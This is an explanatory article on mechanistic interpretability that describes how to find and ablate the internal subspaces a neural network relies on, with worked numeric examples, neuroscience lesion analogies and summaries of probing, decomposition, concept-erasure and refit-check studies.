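# Finding the internal subspaces a neural network relies on, by ablation and trajectory analysis

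## Hidden states, subspaces and what it means to rely on one

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate results, each a long list of numbers. A given ability, such as matching a verb to its subject, may depend on only a small part of those lists. One way to find that part is to remove a candidate while the network runs, measure what the network can no longer do, and follow how its later intermediate results change. This combination of methods has no settled name, and most studies use only some of them. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations.

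### Hidden states and the residual stream

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Its hidden state, or activation, is the list of numbers it holds at one layer at one moment of its computation. Each number is the value of one unit, or neuron.

Much of the recent evidence comes from transformers, the design behind present language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting list of numbers. Every layer then adds something to that list. Researchers call the running list at each token position the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer's update as a plain sum, which in words comes to this:

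state after the layer = state before it + what attention adds + what the feed-forward block adds

Attention uses the states at the current token and all earlier ones, while the feed-forward block processes each token's state separately (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). Information can therefore move between tokens only through attention.

Because each layer adds its output to the state, the state at any depth equals the starting list plus everything the layers have added so far. Information stays in the state unless a later component adds its opposite. Information that enters at layer 3 can therefore still be there at layer 20, and deleting it at layer 10 removes it for all the layers above, unless one of them writes it again.

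### Directions and subspaces

Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of numbers, too many to picture, but a state with only three is a point in three-dimensional space. Each neuron's value gives the point's position along one axis. A direction is an arrow from the origin, and a subspace is every point you can reach by scaling and adding a few chosen arrows. One arrow gives a line, and two arrows that lie along different lines give a plane.

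Suppose this network records whether a noun is singular or plural in the sum of the first two numbers of its hidden state, and the tense of the verb in their difference. At the state (3, 1, 2), the sum is 4 and the difference is 2. Setting the first neuron to zero gives (0, 1, 2), which changes the sum to 1 and the difference to −1, so both pieces of information are damaged. Removing the state's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) instead gives (1, −1, 2), where the sum is 0 and the difference is still 2. This erases whether the noun is singular or plural but preserves the tense, even though it changes the values of both neurons.

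This is why we look in subspaces rather than single neurons, and real networks have the same problem as the toy one. A single neuron often takes part in several unrelated functions, a property called polysemanticity. Barez and colleagues point out that no operation in the residual stream treats the neuron axes differently from any other set of axes, so there is also no particular reason for a feature (the network's representation of some concept) to line up with one of them. But inside the feed-forward blocks, the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so a single neuron can be a sensible unit there.

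A popular explanation of polysemanticity is superposition, in which the network encodes more features than its state has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. In three dimensions, for example, only three directions can all be at right angles to one another, so a fourth must partly overlap with at least one of them. Removing one direction therefore also removes a little of every feature whose direction overlaps with it. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons with mixed functions can also arise in networks that have enough dimensions for every feature.

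Transformers seem to do their internal computation in subspaces. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that each attention head (one of several units that make up an attention layer) and each feed-forward neuron reads from and writes to its own subspaces, and that an earlier component can influence a later one when their subspaces align. *Talking Heads* found a three-dimensional subspace in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in which moving the state changes the position it indexes. Layers also share many of the dimensions they use. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measured about 175 dimensions in use at the busiest of four neighbouring layers and only 183 across all four combined. Four separate subspaces would have needed about six hundred. The 183 dimensions are a small part of the model's width, but there are still enough of them that a search for a three-dimensional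 subspace could easily pick the wrong one.

### Readable, necessary, sufficient

"The model uses this subspace" can mean at least three things, and people often run them together.

It can mean that an observer can *read* a variable from the subspace, usually with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict the variable from hidden states. But the network may not use a variable that a probe can read, just as a laptop's processor makes no use of the fan noise that tells you how hard it is working. Similarly, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, researchers can decode the category of a seen object from activity across broad parts of the human visual system, yet only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) explains that a model can only use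 a property that is extractable from its states, but extractability does not show use. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed properties from a model's states and measured the damage to its main task. Hu and colleagues note that how well a probe could read a property did not reliably track how much the property mattered to the model's behaviour.

A stronger claim is that the subspace is *necessary*, meaning that the behaviour fails without it. The test is ablation, which means removing or neutralising part of the hidden state while the model runs. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* gives an everyday example. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer, picks out the few with no proper picture, and finds that their damage overlaps at the video card. The card is necessary for the picture but not sufficient, since a video card on its own displays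 nothing. If the behaviour survives ablation, the subspace may still have been in use, because the network may hold a second copy of the information or have another route to the same answer.

A subspace is *sufficient* for a behaviour if its content alone produces that behaviour. For example, a saved game copied to a second console lets the game resume at the same spot, so the file is sufficient for reaching that spot. It isn't necessary, because a player could also get there by playing. The equivalent test in a network is activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on an input that contains the relevant information, copies the subspace part of the hidden state into a run on an input that lacks that information, and checks whether the behaviour appears.

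Barez and colleagues define a sufficient component as one that produces the behaviour when only that component is active. But in the patching test they recommend, the rest of the network is still running, on a different input. So a successful patch shows that the content is enough to produce the behaviour when the rest of the network works normally, which is useful to know but weaker than sufficiency as they define it.

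### The logic of lesions

The reasoning behind ablation comes from neuropsychology. For a long time, studying people with brain damage was one of the few ways to infer what a part of the human brain does. If patients with damage to one area lose one function but keep another, that area is presumably involved in the lost function.

This is a single dissociation, which is weak evidence because the lost function may simply be harder, in which case any damage of that size would have impaired it first. In a double dissociation, removing A harms task 1 and spares task 2, while removing B does the reverse. Difficulty alone cannot explain that, because each task would have to be harder than the other. In the standard example, repeated in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

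Modellers have also long lesioned artificial networks. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) describes how early modellers damaged selected parts of small networks to reproduce patients' naming errors and grammatical impairments. Networks are in most ways better suited to lesion studies than patients are, because the experimenter decides exactly where the damage goes, can undo it, and can run the same input again with different damage. Rerunning the input makes a proper control possible. For example, *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) compared each intact model with two damaged versions, one missing parameters thought to be important and the other missing randomly chosen ones. For a subspace, the matching control removes the same number of random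 directions.

Double dissociation can also directly test whether subspaces separate tasks better than neurons do. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks (networks that carry a hidden state from one moment to the next) on eleven cognitive tasks. They compared two tasks with no computation in common, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli was stronger. Their index of double dissociation rises when each removal harms its own task and spares the other. In networks with one type of neuron, whose units mostly served both tasks, removing sets of neurons scored 0.00, and searching for a better assignment of neurons raised the score only to 0.08. Rotating the axes first and removing subspaces scored 0.37, which rose to 0.47 when the axes no longer had to be at right angles.

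The two tasks were therefore separable in this network, even though no grouping of its neurons could show this. In networks with another type of neuron, sets of neurons already scored 0.59, so the advantage of subspaces depends on the network. The paper's evidence for large language and vision models is weaker. Saha and colleagues mainly tested whether similar sentences or images lie close together in the right subspace. This helps show what information can be read from a subspace, but gives little evidence about whether the model needs that subspace.

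A lesion does not show what job the missing part was doing. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* removed transistors one at a time from a processor that ran video games and checked which games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped every game. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations like addition, which one game happens to need at a point where another does not, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the lesions that any of them is a "Donkey Kong transistor".

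A function can fail when a part is disabled even if it doesn't depend on that part. Hu and colleagues report that suddenly silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, while permanently destroying the region causes only a passing deficit. The sudden silencing had disrupted downstream circuits, which could recover without the region. Ablation in a running network looks much more like the sudden silencing, because the network has no chance to relearn.

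The safe conclusion from a double dissociation is that the two removals did different damage, not that the system consists of separate modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* points to a substantial older literature in which double dissociations arise in distributed networks without parts that are separable in any strong sense.

### What a path adds

Scores from before and after an ablation don't show the many hidden states the network passes through between the removal and the answer. The sequence of these states is a trajectory, which one can trace along three axes.

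Along the *layers*, the experimenter follows one token's state up through the network. In a transformer, each step is exactly what one layer added to the state. The steps can differ in size. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) reports that earlier work had found that the last layers often barely change the state, so the prediction is already settled before them.

A trajectory along the *tokens* follows the hidden states at one layer through the text. Jeffrey Elman plotted such trajectories in 1991 for a small recurrent network as it read sentences word by word. In a recurrent network, each state feeds directly into the next, so the path shows the computation moving forward. In a transformer, the state at one token can affect the next token's state only at a higher layer, through attention. A smooth curve over a transformer's tokens may therefore look more like a step-by-step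 computation than it is.

A path of hidden states can run along the *steps in an environment*, with one state for each action an agent takes, such as each move in a game. The network's actions then affect its later inputs. If an ablated agent turns left where the intact agent turned right, it will see a different corridor, and from then on the two paths of hidden states differ partly because the inputs differ. The same happens along the tokens when a model reads text it has just written. The experimenter can avoid this by giving the intact and ablated models the same fixed text.

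Two ablations can leave a model's accuracy unchanged for different reasons, and accuracy alone can't distinguish them. One ablation might never change the hidden state in any way that matters. Another might push the hidden state far off course, but three layers later some other part of the network restores what the ablation removed.

When mice perform a task that makes them wait before moving, activity in a region of the motor cortex predicts the coming movement. Hu and colleagues describe experiments that briefly silenced this region. Silencing it in one hemisphere displaced the pattern of activity, which returned rapidly once the silencing ended. After silencing in both hemispheres, the pattern had not returned by the end of the waiting period. Each hemisphere can evidently hold the plan and restore it in the other. A score at the end of the trial could hardly have revealed this, and even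 tracking the activity over time revealed it only when experimenters compared silencing one hemisphere with silencing both.

### The procedure in order

Put together, the work has five steps.

1. Choose a candidate subspace, with a probe or some other method of picking directions.
2. Remove it while the network runs and, in separate runs, remove equally many random directions.
3. Check that the information has really gone, by training a new probe on the altered states. If the new probe still succeeds, a surviving ability means very little.
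4. Follow what happens next: which tasks fail, which survive, and how the path of hidden states departs from that of the intact network.
5. Repeat the whole thing with other prompts, with other trained copies of the network, and in other sessions, meaning separate runs with their own context and random seed. A subspace that matters for one wording of one question may not matter for the next.

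## Finding candidate subspaces

An experimenter has to pick a subspace before removing it, and a hidden state of several thousand numbers has too many subspaces to test them all. Some methods for finding candidates start from labelled examples, some start from unlabelled hidden states, and some need only the network's weights. These methods only narrow the search to subspaces worth ablating.

### Class means and probes

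The simplest method starts with labelled hidden states, such as states from sentences with a singular subject and states from sentences with a plural one. You average each group and subtract the singular average from the plural one, which gives a direction from the typical singular state to the typical plural state. With more classes, you subtract the overall mean from each class mean and take the subspace that the differences span. The last difference can be computed from the others, so ten classes give at most nine dimensions.

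The classes can be almost anything. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, build a vector for a concept by asking a model about it, recording the hidden state just before the reply, and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. When the classes are tasks, researchers call the centred means task vectors. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied them in small transformers that had to infer a hidden task from a sequence, such as the bias of a die from its rolls. They show that if the state is the sum of an overall mean, a part for the task and a part for the current token, class means, linear probes and two other standard methods all recover the same vectors.

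When the state doesn't split this way, averaging the states still gives a vector, but the vector no longer has a clear meaning. Yan and colleagues' conditions for task vectors failed when they scattered a balanced string of twenty brackets among random tokens, so that no short summary of the recent tokens could replace the full bracket history. Class means can also miss how a network handles unfamiliar tasks. For tasks outside the training set, the transformers often relied on running statistics of the sequence, which they kept in a subspace nearly orthogonal to the task vectors, so removing the task vectors would leave most of that subspace intact.

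A linear probe multiplies each of the same labelled states by a weight matrix with one row per class, then picks the class with the highest score. Only the part of the state that lies in the span of those rows can affect the scores, so this span, called the row space of the matrix, is the candidate subspace.

A probe's weights and the difference between class means can point in different directions. Suppose a state has two numbers, where the first is a signal plus some noise and the second is the same noise. The class means differ only in the first number, but the best probe subtracts the second number from the first because that cancels the noise. If you remove the probe's direction, (1, −1), both numbers become the noise plus half the signal, so the signal is still there. Removing (1, 0), the direction between the class means, leaves only the noise.

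A probe can also miss some copies of a variable when the state holds several, because it needs only one to read the variable well. Iterative nullspace projection addresses this by removing the probe's directions, training a new probe on what remains, and repeating.

The directions a probe finds may also have very little effect on what the network does. Saha and colleagues trained ten recurrent networks that received noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time and had to report whichever one a context signal picked out. They used linear regression, a probe for continuous variables, to find one axis each for motion, colour and context. The motion and colour axes explained about 77% and 76% of the variance in their variables, and the context axis explained over 99.9%. Yet removing any one of these axes changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. They conclude that the computation uses more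 dimensions than a single axis can capture.

### Learning a decomposition

Separate probes for motion and colour may also give overlapping subspaces, so removing one damages the other. To avoid this, Saha and colleagues learn a single change of coordinates that gives each function its own block:

z = Qh = (block A, block B, remainder)

Here h is the hidden state, a vector of D numbers, and Q is a D × D matrix. The sizes of the three blocks (A, B and the remainder) add up to D. Ablating function A means computing z, setting block A to zero, and mapping the result back with the inverse of Q. The remainder holds everything else in the state. Without it, Q would have to put that information into A or B.

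They compare three kinds of Q:

- A *permutation* only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
- A *rotation* mixes neurons but preserves all lengths and angles, so the blocks are subspaces at right angles to each other.
- A *bounded invertible map* can also stretch and shear the space, so the subspaces can meet at other angles.

Each kind includes the one before it, so the most restricted kind that separates the two functions shows how the network arranges them.

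A small example shows why the third kind can succeed where a rotation fails. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, and function A reads the first while function B reads their sum. At the state (3, 1), A reads 3 and B reads 4. Setting the first number to zero gives (0, 1), where B reads 1, so the ablation has damaged both functions. If we instead use the two readings as coordinates, the state becomes z = (3, 4). Setting the first coordinate to zero and mapping back gives the state (0, 4), where A reads 0 and B still reads 4. No rotation can do this, because the directions that A and B read are not at right angles.

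The bound in "bounded invertible map" applies to the condition number, the ratio of the map's largest stretch to its smallest. Without a bound, Q could magnify tiny differences between states until a readout could use them. The bound can still be loose, and in some experiments on vision models the condition number reached about 10,000.

Ordinary gradient descent would soon turn a rotation into a matrix that isn't one, so they train an unrestricted matrix M and compute Q = exp(M − Mᵀ), which is always a rotation. For the invertible map, they combine two such rotations with a set of positive stretches. Permutations are harder because no smooth path connects one to another, so they train a matrix of positive numbers whose rows and columns each sum to one, and round it to the nearest permutation at the end.

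For networks with explicit tasks, the training objective is *task sufficiency*:

loss = error on task A using only block A + error on task B using only block B + penalty

A linear readout for each block learns its task together with Q, while the penalty helps keep Q the required type of matrix. The loss rewards block A for containing enough information to do task A, but no term keeps that information out of block B or the remainder, so the network may not need block A. Saha and colleagues also chose Q partly by its ablation effects, saving it every 100 rounds of training and keeping the version with the largest selective drops in accuracy.

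Pretrained vision and language models don't come with a pair of tasks to train on, so here they use a *contrastive* objective on minimal pairs. These are pairs of inputs that share one property and differ in another. For the content of an image, the partner is the same scene in a different painting style, and for style it is a different scene in the same style. For the meaning of a sentence, the partner is a paraphrase, and for syntax it is a sentence with the same grammatical template but other words. The loss for block A is

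−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ]

where s⁺ is the similarity between an input and its partner within block A, the s⁻ are its similarities to other inputs, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates them. Training pulls partners together and pushes other inputs apart. Because the content partner has a different style, any style information in the content block makes the two look less alike, so the loss tends to drive it out.

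This method depends on the quality of the pairs. Paraphrases often share many words, as Saha and colleagues acknowledge, so a "meaning" block could partly track vocabulary.

### High variance and high use

Principal component analysis needs no labels. It takes a collection of hidden states, subtracts their mean, and finds the direction along which they vary most. Each later direction is the one with the most remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The candidate subspace is the span of the first few directions. You can run the same analysis on task vectors, where averaging has already removed most of the variation within each task.

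Choosing subspaces by variance can fail because variance measures how much the hidden states differ, which may have little to do with what later layers use. For example, the states could vary a lot along a direction that tracks position in the text, while the answer to a question depends on a small shift along another direction. The hidden states alone can't show which direction the network relies on.

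One way to include the network's own weights is to take a singular value decomposition of the output matrix, which requires no data. This matrix, also called the unembedding, turns the final hidden state into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The decomposition gives directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how far a step along each one moves the scores. It seems natural to keep the top directions and ignore the bottom ones.

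Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, sorted the unembedding's singular directions in ten open-weight language models into twenty equal bands by singular value. Xu replaced the part of the state in each band with its average over other documents, and compared the effect with random changes of the same length. Replacing the part in the bottom band moved the scores less than the random changes did, but in every model it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average.

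This is because distance counts every token equally, while the prediction depends mostly on a few plausible ones. Suppose "cup" and "glass" are both likely, and equally so, after "She poured the milk into the". If you raise one score by ε and lower the other by ε, the squared distance is 2ε², and the prediction changes by about ε²/2 on the measure Xu uses. The same change to two very unlikely tokens has the same squared distance but hardly affects the prediction. The bottom band carries a large share of the difference between the leading candidates.

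The bottom band's effect varies widely between documents. It changed the prediction more than random changes did in only 47 to 68% of them, and a tenth of them accounted for most of the excess loss. For the same movement of the scores, a subspace of equal size along high-variance directions exceeded random changes by far less, so the effect is not a general property of those directions. It's therefore better to rank the singular directions by their effect on the prediction than by singular value. When Xu compressed the output matrix, dropping the directions with the least effect raised the loss less than dropping random ones, while dropping those with the smallest singular values raised it more.

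### Splitting the whole space without labels

Task sufficiency and distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation for a variable the experimenter has specified, both require the experimenter to have some idea of what to look for. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2026) start with only the hidden states and divide the whole representation space into orthogonal subspaces.

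Huang and Hahn's method relies on many features being mutually exclusive. If the previous token is "the", it can't also be "a". A network can pack such features into the same subspace without much interference, since only one is active at a time. Within the right subspace, states should therefore bunch along a few lines, and each state should have a close neighbour. A wrong subspace mixes features from different groups, so the states spread out. Huang and Hahn therefore train a rotation that minimises the average distance from each state to its nearest neighbour within each subspace.

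This doesn't determine the sizes of the subspaces. The method starts with many small subspaces of equal size and, during training, repeatedly estimates the mutual information between them, which measures how much you learn about one from knowing the other. It merges subspaces whose mutual information is too high. In a toy network with 40 features in two groups and a 12-dimensional state, the method correctly recovered two six-dimensional subspaces.

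Huang and Hahn also tested the method in GPT-2 Small, where earlier work had traced several computations. They patched one subspace at a time and measured how concentrated the effect was, from 0 if it was spread evenly across subspaces to nearly 1 if it was all in one. Their method averaged 0.71, against 0.21 for random subspaces, 0.38 for the better of two versions of principal components, and 0.56 for groups of features from a sparse autoencoder. They consider anything above 0.6 satisfactory. However, they chose the configuration that scored best on these tests, so 0.71 is probably slightly too high.

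The method can miss small subspaces. Its partitions start from pieces of at least 32 dimensions, so at best it would return the three-dimensional position subspace in GPT-2 together with 29 or more other dimensions. Some of the smaller subspaces it found had no clear interpretation.

### Canonical correlation

Two networks trained separately on the same task will have different hidden states, but may share whatever the task requires. Canonical correlation analysis looks for this common part. It takes the states of both networks on the same inputs and finds one direction in each network so that the projections onto the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds more pairs in the same way, keeping each new pair's projections uncorrelated with those of earlier pairs. The most strongly correlated directions in each network span its candidate subspace.

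Because the networks also share their inputs, both may represent a property such as the brightness of an image without using it. The analysis also ignores how much the states vary along a direction, so with too few examples it can find strong correlations in noise.

The same computation can compare a network's hidden states with its behaviour. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks to navigate mazes and play simple games. Once a network had settled on a route, its hidden states traced a closed loop. They paired a description of each route with the centre of its loop and found correlations above 0.7 in each of the first ten dimensions. A randomised network forced to produce the same actions also showed high correlations, but only in the first three dimensions. So a high correlation in the first few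 dimensions is weak evidence of anything the network learned.

Li and colleagues therefore intervened on these dimensions, which gave much better evidence than the correlations did. Agents that started with the right values in the top correlated dimensions, and random values everywhere else, found the best route after about 50 steps instead of 250. Randomising only the top dimensions removed this advantage.

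### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

The singular vectors of the output matrix apply to the last layer, where no later layer can alter the state. The logit lens, an older technique, applies the output matrix to earlier layers too, ignoring the layers in between. This becomes unreliable further from the output, because those layers change how the state encodes information. The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues instead uses a linear map to approximate the average effect of those layers.

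The construction has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and take the hidden state at some layer and token position. Calculate how much each number in the final-layer state would change, at this position and all later ones, for a tiny change in each number of the chosen state. The resulting table of rates is a Jacobian matrix.
2. Average these matrices over starting positions, later positions and a thousand prompts that resemble ordinary training text. This gives one matrix J per layer.
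3. Multiply the output matrix by J. Each row of the product is a vector for one token in the vocabulary.

Pushing the state along the vector for "lightning" makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to output "lightning" now or later. Averaging Jacobians across prompts matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt also reflects how the model uses a concept in that prompt. If the prompt asks for a capital city, a state that represents France may make the model more likely to output "Paris". Averaging over a thousand varied prompts mostly removes these prompt-specific effects and leaves the general tendency to output "France".

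The lens only covers concepts that have a single token of their own, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. A Jacobian describes the effects of small changes, so it may predict the effects of large ones poorly.

These vectors may span the whole state space, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the state has dimensions, so their span may not be a useful candidate. Gurnee and colleagues observed that only a few of the vectors are strongly active at once. They define the *J-space* as all weighted sums of at most k of the vectors, with weights of zero or more, where k is usually no larger than 25.

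Despite its name, the J-space is a union of cones, not a linear subspace. Each choice of k vectors gives one cone. When k = 1, the cones are rays from the origin, one per token. A linear subspace contains the negative of each of its points and the sum of any two. But adding a point on the "soccer" ray to a point on the "rugby" ray generally gives a point on neither.

An ordinary subspace can be removed from every state with the same projection, but removing the J-space requires an algorithm to search for the few vectors that best reconstruct each state, and those vectors can change from one token to the next. A fair random control should therefore run the same search over a set of random vectors, since a fixed random subspace can't adapt to each state.

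The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the hidden states at any layer, yet swapping the J-space part of a concept's vector changed the model's reports far more often than swapping the rest. A subspace's share of the variance can therefore understate how much the model uses it.

### Choosing the number of dimensions

With class means and probes, the number of classes limits the subspace's dimension. With most other methods, the experimenter has to choose the dimension k. If k is too small, the ablation may leave enough information for the network to keep working, as it did when Saha and colleagues removed single axes. If k is too large, the ablation damages everything the network does. In a network with D units, even a random k-dimensional subspace contains, on average, k/D of the squared length of any state. With 256 units, removing 15 random dimensions removes about 6% of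 the squared length, and removing 50 removes about 20%.

A good way to choose the number of dimensions, k, is to try several values and see where the effect of the ablation levels off. This is better than keeping enough principal components to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 90%, as people often do, because a component's variance doesn't measure how much the network uses it. For the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues tried blocks of 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 50 dimensions. With the invertible map, the separation between the two functions grew until about 15 to 20 dimensions and then levelled off. With permutations and rotations, it stayed near zero at every size, so increasing k didn't make up for using the wrong kind of map.

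Automatic methods mostly replace one choice by the experimenter with another. Huang and Hahn's merging procedure sets the size of each subspace, but the experimenter still picks the merging threshold. For the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues choose k, the maximum number of token vectors that can be active at once. They call their choice somewhat arbitrary and vary it between experiments.

### Held-out data

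In a space with thousands of dimensions, it's easy to find directions that fit a given set of examples. A linear probe on states of 4,000 numbers can almost always separate 1,000 examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Finding the directions, choosing k, and measuring the ablation's effect therefore each require a separate set of examples.

Xu used 512 documents to calculate the average state and a separate 1,024 to measure the effects. Saha and colleagues ran their ablations on 500 new trials per task, and tested their language blocks on sentences from a different dataset than the one they trained on. Using a different dataset is a harder test than holding out random examples, which may share a template with the training examples. A subspace that tracks the template could then be mistaken for one that tracks the meaning.

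It also helps to repeat the whole search with the labels shuffled. When Saha and colleagues did this for the motion and colour networks, their index of double dissociation fell from 0.26 to 0.01. Random maps with the same stretches as the learned ones scored about 0.001. So the flexibility of the invertible map can't explain the separation by itself.

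## Removing a subspace and checking that it is gone

Removing a candidate subspace takes one line of algebra, but a network often holds the same information in other directions too, so the information can survive the removal. Before interpreting a drop in accuracy, the experimenter has to know whether the information is gone and how much removing any subspace of that size would have lowered accuracy.

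### Ways to remove a subspace

An ablation replaces part of the hidden state with something that doesn't depend on the current input. The usual replacements are zero, the average over many inputs, or the value from another input. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, set whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks to zero. Their conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with averages.

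To do this to a subspace, you first have to split the state h into the part inside the subspace and the rest. Put the chosen directions in the rows of a matrix W. The part inside the subspace is Ph, where

P = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W

and projection ablation subtracts it: h′ = h − Ph. With a single direction v of length one, Ph is just (h·v)v. If h = (3, 1, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), then h·v = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, so Ph = (1.56, 2.08, 0) and h′ = (1.44, −1.08, 2). The new state has no component along v, since 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0.

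The factor (WWᵀ)⁻¹ matters when the rows of W are not at right angles to each other. The rows (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) span the plane of the first two numbers, so removing them from (3, 1, 2) should leave (0, 0, 2). Subtracting the projection onto each row separately takes away (3, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 0), which leaves (−2, −1, 2). This counts the overlap between the two rows twice, and the factor corrects for it.

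The three replacements then look like this, where μ is the average state and h₂ is the state from another input:

- *zero*: h′ = h − Ph
- *mean*: h′ = h − Ph + Pμ
- *resampled*: h′ = h − Ph + Ph₂

Zeroing, averaging and resampling all delete what the subspace holds about the current input, but they differ in how unusual the resulting state is. Suppose the component along v always lies between 2 and 3 in normal use. Setting it to zero produces a state that the later layers never receive in normal use, and they may fail for that reason alone. Setting it to an average of 2.5 gives (2.94, 0.92, 2), which is much closer to a normal state. Resampling takes the component from another input, so its value is also normal, but it carries information about that input, and the network may give that input's answer. The result also varies from draw to draw, so resampling requires many draws.

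Another variant subtracts too much: h′ = h − γPh, with γ greater than 1. With γ = 2, the example becomes (−0.12, −3.16, 2), whose component along v is −2.6 instead of 2.6. This tests something different from ordinary removal, though it is tempting when ordinary removal has little effect. Only γ = 1 gives the component the same value for every input. Any other value rescales the component or flips its sign, and a new probe can learn the new scale. If the behaviour changes at γ = 2 but not at γ = 1, the network responds to changes along v, but there's no evidence yet that it relies on the information normally represented there.

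### Erasing a concept with the smallest edit

Projection removes only the directions in W, and other directions may also carry the concept. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves that a linear classifier can achieve no lower loss than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean state. This holds for any of the convex loss functions normally used to train such classifiers. So to hide a concept from all linear probes, an edit has to make the class means equal.

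Projecting out the differences between the class means does this, and researchers call that method mean projection. But many other linear edits do it as well. LEACE picks the one that moves the states least, in average squared distance. It first rescales the space so that the states vary equally in every direction, a step known as whitening. It then finds the part of each whitened state that lies in the span of the class-mean differences, undoes the whitening, and subtracts the result:

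h′ = h − S⁻¹AS(h − μ)

Here S does the whitening and A is the projection onto the whitened class-mean differences.

In the earlier example, the state's first number is a signal plus some noise, and its second number is the same noise. Mean projection sets the first number to zero, leaving (0, noise). LEACE uses the second number to identify the noise in the first and subtracts only the signal, leaving (noise, noise). Both methods remove the signal, but mean projection also removes the noise in the first number, which a later layer may need for something other than this concept.

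The guarantee covers only linear classifiers on the data used to fit the edit. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) checks that its LEACE edit reduces the covariance between state and label to almost zero on the fitting data, but warns that some dependence may remain on test data.

### Where to cut

If an experimenter edits only one token's state, the other tokens may still hold the information, and attention in the next layer can bring it back. Editing every token at one layer prevents this, but later layers can still recompute the property from whatever is left. *Amnesic Probing* removed part-of-speech information from single layers of BERT, a 2018 Google language model, and trained new probes on all the layers above. The new probes were only 6 to 13 percentage points worse than usual after removals in the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points worse after removals in higher layers.

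To keep a property out of the whole network, *LEACE* edits every layer, a procedure it calls concept scrubbing. It fits an eraser at the first layer, applies it, runs the next layer on the edited states, fits an eraser there, and so on. The order matters because an edit at layer 1 changes the states at layer 2, so an eraser fitted to the original layer 2 states may not remove the property from the edited ones.

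The test removed part-of-speech information from seven language models and measured their loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing the same number of random dimensions left it at 0.69. An older method that doesn't correct for correlations between features raised the loss to 3.24, so using that method alone would greatly overestimate how much the model relies on parts of speech.

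Even the LEACE figures may be too high for some models. Three of the four models from another family, Pythia, ended up with a higher loss than a predictor that guesses tokens by their frequency alone. Losing part-of-speech information can't explain that by itself, so editing every layer probably also pushed these models into internal states they couldn't process properly.

The probe and the ablation must also act on the same tensor, meaning the same array of numbers inside the program. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows how easily this can go wrong when comparing transformers with Mamba, a design that carries a running state from token to token. In the software, a Mamba block returns its own output separately from the residual stream, which doesn't yet include that output. Someone who saves only the stream gets the state from one block earlier. The relative difference between that state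 and the correct one is 0.31 in the middle of the network and over 0.90 at either end. In the software for Pythia, a transformer, the last saved state has already gone through a final rescaling that the others haven't.

If the probe and the ablation use different tensors, the code still runs and the results look normal. An earlier reading of Jiang's own experiments was that a pretrained Mamba had no layer where removing the probe's direction did much harm, but this was only because of such a mismatch. Once the tensors matched, removing the direction at one layer reduced the model's above-chance accuracy on a bracket-counting task by 46%.

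### The refit check

The most common ablation in this kind of work removes the single direction that a probe has found for a variable. People read a large drop in accuracy as a sign that the network needs the variable, and no drop as a sign that it doesn't. Both readings assume that the ablation removed the variable completely. Jiang tested this assumption by training a new probe on the ablated states.

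The main experiments used small networks with four layers and 128 numbers per state, trained on three tasks. In *Parity*, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. In *S₃*, it tracks the order of three objects through a series of shuffles, so there are six possible answers. In *Dyck-2*, it reads two kinds of brackets and reports how deeply they are nested. Jiang trained five designs on each task: a transformer, Mamba, its successor Mamba-2, and two older recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU. Each pairing of design and task was trained with four random seeds, for a total of 60 networks.

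New probes trained after the ablation did about as well as the original ones. For Mamba on Parity, accuracy was 0.987 before the ablation and 0.988 after. For the transformer on Dyck-2, it was 1.000 both times. Probe accuracy changed by no more than 0.02 in 58 of the 60 networks. Removing the original probe's whole row space, which has ten dimensions on Dyck-2, didn't stop new probes from recovering the information either.

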